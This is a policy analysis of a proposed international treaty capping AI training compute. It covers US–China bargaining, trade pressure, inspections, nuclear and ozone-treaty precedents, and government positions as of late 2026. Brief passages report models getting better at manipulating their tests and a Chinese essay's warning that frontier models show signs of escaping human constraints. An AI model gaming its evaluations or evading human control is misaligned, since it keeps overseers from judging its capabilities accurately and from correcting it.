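A deal can still be worthwhile for the state that is ahead. Suppose that in the illustrative game a leader has an 80% chance of winning if both race. With no risk of catastrophe, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 from racing, slightly more than the 5 it gets from mutual restraint. Even a 1% chance of catastrophe makes the deal better. A leader certain to win would prefer to race until that chance reached about 4.5%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies chips that could enforce agreements,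 reaches a similar result for a leader with an 80% chance of winning, given plausible values for victory and disaster. It adds that the laggard could offer concessions if the leader still hesitated.

A treaty can bind both sides at once by taking effect only when enough important states have ratified it, so that nobody has to go first. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests leaving the general speed of development alone and agreeing in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown. These could include AI doing much more of the research by itself, or models becoming better at manipulating their tests. The leading state might accept this arrangement more readily than a cap, because it wouldn't restrict that state until the signs appeared. But the two states would have to agree on what the signs mean just when one of them has the most to lose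 by stopping.

Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China and expects each state's willingness to sign to depend heavily on that gap. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members update their chip registers every 90 days, so a member could cheat between updates for a period equal to over two-fifths of that lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem and finds that a deal holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. A leader that slows down alone shortens that time even if it stays ahead.

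Some of the fear may rest on mistaken beliefs about the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that some Americans deliberately exaggerate the Chinese threat. It warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if belief in a race spreads. Governments could test such beliefs with little effort by exchanging information about large projects, but a state with a secret project would have a strong reason to give a falsely reassuring account.

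### Permanent second place and trade throttling

A state that is behind has the opposite worry, that it may stay behind for as long as the limit lasts. Chinese experts quoted in the newspaper *Global Times* said that the American camps for and against a slowdown both want to contain China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with its own interest in that message, but the suspicion is easy to understand. A columnist in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the Americans and Soviets slowly built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and getting the reply, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

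Suppose that in the game China values a deal at −5 instead of 5, because the deal fixes it in second place. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, an even race is worth −1, so China would rather race than sign. Even if it signed, it would gain by cheating while the United States complied, unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 13.6%, three times the earlier threshold.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will reject any pacing deal that makes its second place permanent. They argue that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten "trade throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. They were writing shortly after Amodei and other company heads had called for a slowdown.

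In the game, a threat to restrict trade lowers the value of racing. The threat is meant to get China to sign and then to keep it from cheating. The next table shows how costly the threatened restrictions would have to be for China, still assuming a 1% chance of catastrophe.

| What the deal is worth to China | Cost needed to make signing better than an even race | Cost needed to make compliance better than cheating |
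|---|---|---|
| 5 (an equal deal) | none | more than 3.9 |
| −5 (permanent second place) | more than 4 | more than 13.9 |

The comparison suggests that throttling works best together with a fair offer. A threat large enough to keep China in an equal deal would be far too small to make it accept second place. Using a threat to keep China in second place would also fit the suspicion that the whole project is containment. If the United States visibly accepted the same limit, China could see the threat as part of a bargain and might find it easier to give in.

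The threat also has to be believable, and recent events make it less so. In 2025 the United States and China raised trade and technology restrictions against each other, then negotiated away most of the increases. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. Beijing might reasonably conclude that Washington would back down again.

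Throttling would also hurt the United States. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American business more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. China can also retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes American farmers losing billions of dollars in soybean sales in 2025 while trade talks stalled, and China has shown it will withhold critical minerals.

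A gradual threat is more credible than a complete embargo because the United States could afford to carry out the early steps. Congress could make the threat more credible by writing the steps into law, so that a refusal to negotiate or a failed inspection would trigger them automatically. Allies would have to join in, or Chinese exporters would sell elsewhere. Even then, trade pressure usually takes months or years to change a government's mind, and a seven-month lead in AI might not last that long.

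NIPP, an American defence think tank, argued in July 2026 that China habitually takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its national power to escape their enforcement. This is a stronger objection to rewards given in advance than to throttling, which the United States could apply without asking a Chinese court or an international panel.

In an earlier paper, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib proposed that both countries back a single laboratory, the best in the world, so that neither would come second or need to beat the other. However, each would have to let its rival work with its best researchers and methods, which would help the rival greatly if the partnership failed. The joint laboratory would also keep building more powerful AI, so the two governments would still need to agree when it should stop.

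Equality in capability, the concession most likely to bring China in, would make good inspections more important even without a shared laboratory. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, a secret advance by a rival at the same capability leaves less time to respond than one by a rival far behind. A deal between equals holds only if a cheater would need a fairly long lead to gain a decisive advantage.

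### Inspection, lost growth and a say in the rules

Intrusive inspections would deter many governments, even those that don't want to race. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would be especially demeaning for countries other than the United States and China, because American and Chinese inspectors could veto their larger training runs and they would have no veto in return.

Neighbouring states might accept each other's inspectors at their data centres more easily than a superpower's, which could help bring them into an AI agreement. Argentina and Brazil refused for decades to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because they thought it unfair. In 1991 they set up a joint agency through which each inspects the other's nuclear sites, and both joined the treaty later in the decade. Friendly neighbours could overlook each other's violations, however, so the United States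 and China would want some check of their own. Argentina and Brazil had also begun to settle their rivalry before the inspections started, which the United States and China have not done.

Unlike other costs of joining, lost economic gains grow over time. A member gives up only slightly better models in the first year of a cap, but after ten years it has given up whatever a decade of progress would have brought. Scher and colleagues try to limit the loss by allowing exceptions to the training limits for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including supervised runs above the cap. These exceptions would satisfy a health ministry more than a finance ministry that hopes general-purpose AI will raise productivity across the economy.

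Richer members could compensate poorer ones with money or computing capacity. But nobody knows how much the forgone AI would have been worth, so the amount would have to be settled by political bargaining. A government that believed the most optimistic forecasts would never consider it enough.

States might also refuse because two powers wrote the rules. The draft lets the Executive Council invite other members to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote. It also makes the council's members pay the regular budget, which is a small benefit to the other members. A larger council with real votes, like the one in the draft published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would be fairer but slower, and harder for the two powers to accept. A compromise might give other members a vote on inspections and exceptions while leaving the cap itself to the two powers.

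### The states that never joined the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Any other country has to join as a state without nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired the bomb.

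India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have let China keep its weapons while requiring India to permanently give up the option of building its own. Indian governments called this discriminatory, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan would not join unless India did, and it tested its own weapons in 1998, weeks after India tested again. Israel, surrounded by hostile states, did not trust anyone else to guarantee its survival. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

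They stayed outside out of fear and a desire for status, and the treaty did little to address either. It also imposed no automatic penalty for staying outside. After India's test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict nuclear trade, but their governments often had other priorities. In the 1980s, the United States sent Pakistan large amounts of aid because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its main trade restriction, although India had not joined the treaty. Other governments could see that an important country might eventually receive many of the treaty's benefits without joining.

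An AI agreement that followed the draft would apply one cap to every country, which would make it less openly unequal. But countries whose companies had already trained models above the cap could keep using them, and a government without such models might resent this much as India resented the 1967 cut-off. Sharing access to those models would reduce the resentment.

Exclusion should be more effective for AI than for nuclear weapons, because an outsider needs advanced AI chips to build a leading model today, and far fewer countries can make those chips than can produce material for a bomb. But while the world has lived with three nuclear outsiders, Scher and colleagues compare the creation of one superintelligence by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so in their view an AI agreement could not tolerate even one similar failure.

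### Disbelief in the danger

A government that puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 1% will behave differently from one that puts it at 10%, however well designed the treaty is. Nuclear negotiators had photographs of Hiroshima as evidence of the danger. Finke notes that many states that signed nuclear treaties presumably believed strongly in that danger, whereas belief in the risks of AI may be weaker.

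Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race endangers even its winner, so every leading nation that understands this has a strong reason to cooperate. They are right, but in the illustrative game both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing at every level of danger, including zero. Understanding the danger therefore matters more for removing the temptation to cheat than for giving states a reason to cooperate.

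Roussel and colleagues think governments are starting to understand the risk from advanced AI. Their evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries that year, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This shows that the subject has become respectable, but it is much weaker evidence that any leader would give up an advantage because of the risk. The poll also covers Americans rather than Chinese officials, whose beliefs matter just as much.

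Evidence that a sceptical government can produce itself is probably the best way to persuade it. States could run the same tests on their own models and compare results, or report serious incidents to one another. A government is less likely to see a foreign company's warning as a commercial trick if its own scientists have seen the same behaviour. But a convincing demonstration may come only when models are already very dangerous, and tests that find nothing would strengthen the sceptics' case even if the tests were poor.

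Until governments agree about the worst case, negotiators can appeal to other fears. Wagman argues that neither the United States nor China gains from losing control of AI that can copy itself or help with biological attacks. A state that dismisses superintelligence might sign for these reasons, although it would probably want a higher cap or a shorter agreement.

### Profit from hosting and the example of the ozone treaty

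A state with cheap electricity could host training runs that other countries forbid and collect rent and taxes from the AI companies. The more countries forbid these runs, the more it can charge. Its government might also tell itself that refusing would be pointless because the companies would go somewhere else.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with a similar problem. If members had only stopped making CFCs, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty. The protocol therefore required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members and, a few years later, exports to them. Members also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

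These trade restrictions grew stronger with each new member. An outsider could still trade with most countries when few had joined, but as more joined, it had fewer places to sell its goods and buy supplies. An outsider could escape the restrictions by showing that it was following the limits, so the penalty depended more on its conduct than on whether it had signed.

The protocol also didn't require any state to go first, because it could take effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 2009, the protocol and its parent convention became the first treaties that every state in the world had ratified.

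States joined the Montreal Protocol for reasons besides its trade measures. A handful of companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and were developing substitutes to sell instead. Scientists had also measured the damage to the ozone layer over Antarctica. Joining was fairly cheap, and the protocol's fund made it cheaper for poor countries. Nobody has a substitute for more capable AI that would give a government the same economic and military advantages at lower risk.

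AI also crosses borders much more easily than refrigerators. Members could deny chips to a host country, the closest equivalent to the export ban, and forbid their companies to train models there or buy services from companies that do. But customs officers cannot stop a file of model weights, and customers can disguise their location. The ozone treaty took 22 years from signature to reach universal membership. That delay was tolerable because a small country that went on using CFCs did only a little harm, whereas one successful host could be enough to defeat an AI agreement.

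Members of an AI agreement could put pressure on permissive hosts that haven't signed by publishing a list of them, so that investors, insurers and chip suppliers stay away. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that works against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat business with those countries more cautiously. A host with rich backers might accept the lost business, and a list would have little effect on a project that the state pays for itself.

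### Chips and models as pressure and reward

For most countries, the strongest inducement to join is hardware, because they want access to AI and have no advanced chip industry. They could not win an AI race, so a cap rules out little that they could have built alone.

The draft by Scher and colleagues uses this dependence both to reward members and to put pressure on outsiders. Sales of AI chips between members are normally approved, while sales to outsiders are normally refused. Members also may not sell outsiders other advanced chips unless the agreement's technical body authorises and tracks the sale. The definition covers anything made with manufacturing processes of 28 nanometres or finer, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Much of an outsider's electronics trade could therefore depend on permission from an organisation it had refused to join. The threat of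 losing that trade is far more serious than the threat of losing AI chips, but it is probably too severe to use often, since it would hurt ordinary people and the companies that sell to them.

Outsiders could still rent AI chips located in member countries, where inspectors can watch what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could later also block rental, along with access to finished models over the internet. Allowing rental at first is sensible because it gives an outsider something to lose and less reason to build its own data centres.

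Export controls can also sort countries into tiers, as the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule did for American chips before President Trump repealed it in 2025. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends keeping some system of tiers while giving better terms to partners such as India, Israel and Poland and using chips as leverage. An AI agreement could reserve the best tier for its members. But India and Israel never joined the nuclear treaty, and if they received the best terms simply for being useful partners, they would again have less reason to sign.

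Control over access to models also gives a state leverage. In July 2026, The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* reported that the United States had briefly curbed foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Jacob Helberg, an American official, said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe. Whatever the aim, foreign customers learned that Washington could cut off tools they relied on.

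Restricting access to AI can backfire. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American controls raised the cost of AI development in China, and suggests that they may also have increased the appeal of models that users can run and adapt on their own machines. A government that fears losing access can download a Chinese open model and keep it. An agreement should therefore guarantee members access for as long as they comply, with an independent body judging compliance. Access is worth much less to a member if a foreign president can withdraw it over an unrelated dispute.

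China itself is a harder case, because it has a chip industry and long experience of evading controls. American policy on selling it chips has also been inconsistent. In August 2025, the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). If China can simply buy the chips, it has little reason to accept limits on AI in exchange for them.

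China may not even want American chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) makes this point about the December deal, and ChinaFile reports that Chinese regulators had already told companies not to buy Nvidia's products. The regulators presumably wanted to protect domestic chipmakers, but the scale of the smuggling suggests that Chinese developers still want the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls*, a podcast from November 2026, describes a new American rule meant to close some gaps that China has exploited, but says doubts remain about enforcement.

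Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, says Washington can either strike deals with China or strictly enforce its chip controls, and expects something in between. For an AI agreement, this middle path may be the worst of the three. Loose controls let China become able to do without American chips, and controls without an offer give it no reason to negotiate. The controls would be more useful if the United States enforced them and also stated which limits both sides would have to accept for the controls to end.

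Rewards that improve a country's AI capabilities also make it easier for that country to leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a state that joins, builds a chip industry with the members' help and then withdraws. Their draft therefore requires the Executive Council to agree unanimously before anyone transfers chipmaking machines, even between members, and lets the Council limit the total number of AI chips produced each year. Chips are a safer reward than chipmaking machines because they wear out or become obsolete within several years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. Rented computing time is safer still, since the members can cut it off in a day, but it would appeal least to a country that joined to escape dependence on foreigners.

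## What governments have said and signed so far

As of early December 2026, no government has accepted a binding limit on how capable its AI systems may become. Some have passed laws on testing and disclosure, several American companies have made promises to the White House, and the United States and China have agreed to talk. Under nearly all of these measures, a developer may build a stronger model as long as it tests, reports or publishes something.

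| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Testing, disclosure and sale |
| California's SB 53 | Binding state law | Disclosure |
| China's generative AI rules | Binding | Public services |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary promises by companies | Internal safety teams and audits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in the US Congress | Capability |
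| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed, not binding | Exchange of information |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Described by one side only | Use |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal | Oversight, disclosure, checks and use |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Established | Scientific advice and discussion |

### The United States

President Trump objects on principle to slowing down AI. On 14 September 2026, ten days before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that the only guardrail America needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang while Huang was on stage and told the audience that Amodei's call for pacing "won't stop our progress", according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026).

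The administration is equally opposed to international rules. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued for rejecting global governance in favour of national sovereignty over AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States would have to reverse that position before it could join an agreement that lets foreign inspectors halt American training runs.

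US officials want to examine AI models before the public gets them. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access for security reviews (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for such reviews. The government still had not published the framework by 9 September, when a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what happens if a reviewer finds something dangerous. Since the framework is voluntary, a company could presumably release the model anyway.

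The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments about how companies manage risk. Its name is misleading because "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, and neither deadline concerns how capable a model may be.

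The binding American rules come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That threshold is a hundred times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, but it only determines who has to disclose.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress that would limit capability itself. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objects, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), that the bill would apply to existing systems. Any law of this kind faces the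 same difficulty, because a list of precursors broad enough to give officials early warning may well include models that millions of people already use.

The bill has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Casar has named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban would not affect most existing products, but officials would have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement. METR found the speed-up from such help hard to estimate, even with access to Anthropic's internal data. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). Trump could veto either version, and an American law would not bind China.

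### China

Chinese leaders speak more readily than Trump about controlling AI. At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times (CCTV News, *独家视频丨习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下*, 2026). At the White House in September, he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). A government can insist on human control and still want the most powerful systems possible, so these calls do not imply a cap on capability.

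China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services they offer the public could influence opinion. The rules do not apply to developers that offer nothing to the public in China, so they largely do not regulate training inside a laboratory.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Since the life cycle includes training, the new rules might give officials some say over large training runs. However, safety standards need not limit how capable models may be, so a developer could meet them while continuing to scale up.

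Later that month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay is not government policy and does not commit China to a cap. But it makes it harder to argue that Beijing regards the danger as an American invention, and worried Chinese officials can now cite the Party's own journal.

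But two months earlier, on the day of Trump's post about guardrails, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, had called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. A government can hold both positions, taking the danger seriously while distrusting the Americans who propose to slow down.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (June 2026) explains that distrust. It examines a report of 4 June in which Anthropic warned that AI might be able to build its own successors within two years. The company proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together, provided that each could verify what the others were doing. The paper notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and that it released two new models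 on 9 June. It argues that figures presented as evidence of danger also advertise Anthropic's technology to investors, and that a pause would make it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

Fudan University also raises practical objections. Laboratories could train models secretly in private data centres, and thousands of smaller companies and open-source groups would be outside any deal between the leaders. New models appear so often that several generations might pass while diplomats negotiated. The university also says that in May 2026 eight American technology firms agreed to put advanced AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

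Americans such as Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks also make the argument about Anthropic's motives, but it has little bearing on whether the danger is real. Large training runs are harder to hide than Fudan's analysts suggest. Their point about classified networks is stronger, because neither government is likely to let the other inspect its military data centres, so the projects a cap is meant to stop could run there.

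### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, traces the AI talks between the United States and China back to 2023, when Xi and President Biden agreed to hold them officially. The two sides first met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

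During Xi's state visit in September, China and the United States agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round set for November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The previous round was presumably the trade talks a few days earlier, where the two teams also discussed AI (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China afterwards described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

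The American and Chinese governments used different names for the subject of their talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But the Chinese State Council's text, quoted alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), uses only the term "AI". The difference is harmless in a press release, but it could cause serious trouble in a treaty banning superintelligence, because American officials now use nearly the same term for AI in general, including chatbots.

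Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements would not restrain AI development in either country and include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore regards them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Commentators often compare the incident channel to the hotline that Moscow and Washington opened in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The comparison is partly encouraging because the two powers later limited their nuclear missiles, although that took another nine years.

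Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which AI incidents would justify using the channel. Some of this was on the agenda for November. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, negotiators ran short of time in September and left the details for the next round. The post proposes that the two sides define which risks are serious and which model behaviour counts as a severe loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. It also calls for other countries to have more say.

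US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations for the dialogue with China. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development.

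A common definition of a serious incident would still be worth having, because Wagman's proposal to agree in advance on warning signs that trigger a slowdown would need something very similar. The channel is less useful for that purpose, because it operates only after something has gone wrong and depends on a government's willingness to admit it. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such a rule would go well beyond incident reports, but it would regulate only release, so a company could still train the model and use it internally.

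It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November Caixin still described it as due that month, and neither government appears to have published an account of a session by early December. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November may have been meant to serve as that round, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. The incident channel may be further along, since Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, said in the CCTV News programme that he understood it was already operating.

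### Military AI and the Shenzhen meeting

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first on "any military decisions" and later on "major" operations. A rule requiring humans to take part in every military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, but a rule covering only the launch of major operations would let it do so once somebody had ordered the attack.

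China's account does not settle which version the leaders meant. In the state news agency Xinhua's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report mentions an action plan for relations in general but no agreement on military AI, though Xinhua may have left it out. Until Beijing confirms the understanding, it rests on one American official's description. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

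The Lima statement on nuclear weapons covers less, but both governments have acknowledged it. Like the Shenzhen understanding, it limits how armed forces use AI but not how capable they can make it. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within two seconds is still formally involved in the decision.

More careful human involvement can catch an AI error before anyone acts on it, as in a case CNN reported in September. An American patrol was preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said the ship was carrying nuclear material. According to CCTV News, an officer took a closer look just before the operation and found that an analyst had written the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

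Competition continued the same week. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Europe, Britain and the United Nations

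The European Union's AI Act probably comes closest to a capability limit among the laws in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw a model from the European market. A treaty could include many of the same provisions, but the act does not forbid training above the threshold, and a developer that fails to satisfy the Commission can still sell its model elsewhere.

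On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

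The proposed compact covers four subjects but would not cap AI capability. The speech points towards a stricter version, because a promise not to let AI improve itself without human direction would rule out one kind of development. Governments would still have to define how much human direction is enough.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact, since it includes the United States, China, India and the European Union. But it works by consensus and cannot make binding law. One of its meetings in 2026 ended without a joint communiqué, to China's regret, according to a headline from 玉渊谭天. A compact that all members would sign is therefore likely to be weaker than Burnham's speech.

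The United Nations has a broader membership, but its work on AI is more limited. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel may assess evidence but may not prescribe policy or cover military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections.

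This process does not currently limit AI, but it could help a future agreement. To decide when to raise a conditional cap like Finke's, members would need scientific advice from outside the companies and the two leading powers. The panel could provide it if the United States were willing to consider it. The calls for pacing that leaders made at the United Nations in September were not binding.

### India's priorities

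India's government worries mainly that its people and companies will have too little AI. Its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (November 2025) list "innovation over restraint" among their principles and rely largely on existing law to deal with harm. They also give a national AI safety institute a role in testing and research. The guidelines set no limit on AI capability, and the government has little reason to want one while it is still trying to build up the country's AI industry.

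India subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers through a programme that had about 38,000 AI chips by late 2025. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and could work together, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about seven hours and one of 10²⁷ about ten months. Actual runs would take longer, because many of the chips are slower and they belong to different providers. India could therefore probably accept the higher cap for several years without giving up anything it could otherwise have built. Under the lower cap, it would have to place most of its national programme under inspection and forgo models like those American and Chinese companies already have.

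At the New Delhi summit, the White House promoted American exports as a way for partner countries to acquire advanced AI under their own control. As long as the United States sells chips on those terms, which are more attractive to India, it will have trouble persuading India to accept a treaty that puts the chips under international supervision.

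## Enforcing the limit when a major power refuses to join

A small country that wants to train a forbidden model has to get its chips from abroad, and members can refuse to supply them. A major power is much harder to stop. China makes its own AI chips, can answer sanctions by withholding minerals that other countries need, and has nuclear weapons, which would make any state reluctant to bomb its data centres. It could also sell chips, computing time or finished models to other countries outside the agreement, and the limit would then fail there too.

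Scher and colleagues largely avoid this case by making the United States and China joint founders of their coalition and expecting the two together to win over or suppress nearly every other state. But either could refuse to join. The US government currently rejects both a slowdown and international rules, and if it stayed outside, the members would start behind it in AI. The Netherlands and South Korea could withhold the lithography machines and memory that American chip companies rely on, but both countries rely on American military protection. Russia would be a different kind of outsider because its nuclear weapons protect it well but its AI industry is weak.

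### How quickly an outsider could pass the cap

Breakout time is how long a state that ignores the limit needs to build a forbidden system. For the training run itself, it is the size of the run divided by the speed of the chips. If each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them perform 10²⁰, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

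| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

Real runs would take perhaps twice as long, because chips rarely reach their rated speed in training. The developer also needs data, working code and time for failed attempts, but a country with a large AI industry already has most of that.

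Members could hardly react before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP ended. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain itself. A member with 100,000 chips could finish about a dozen forbidden runs before the first deadline, and an outsider has no duty to answer. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, a run that reached it would take nearly four months on the same chips, which is long enough for urgent diplomacy but usually too short for trade pressure to work.

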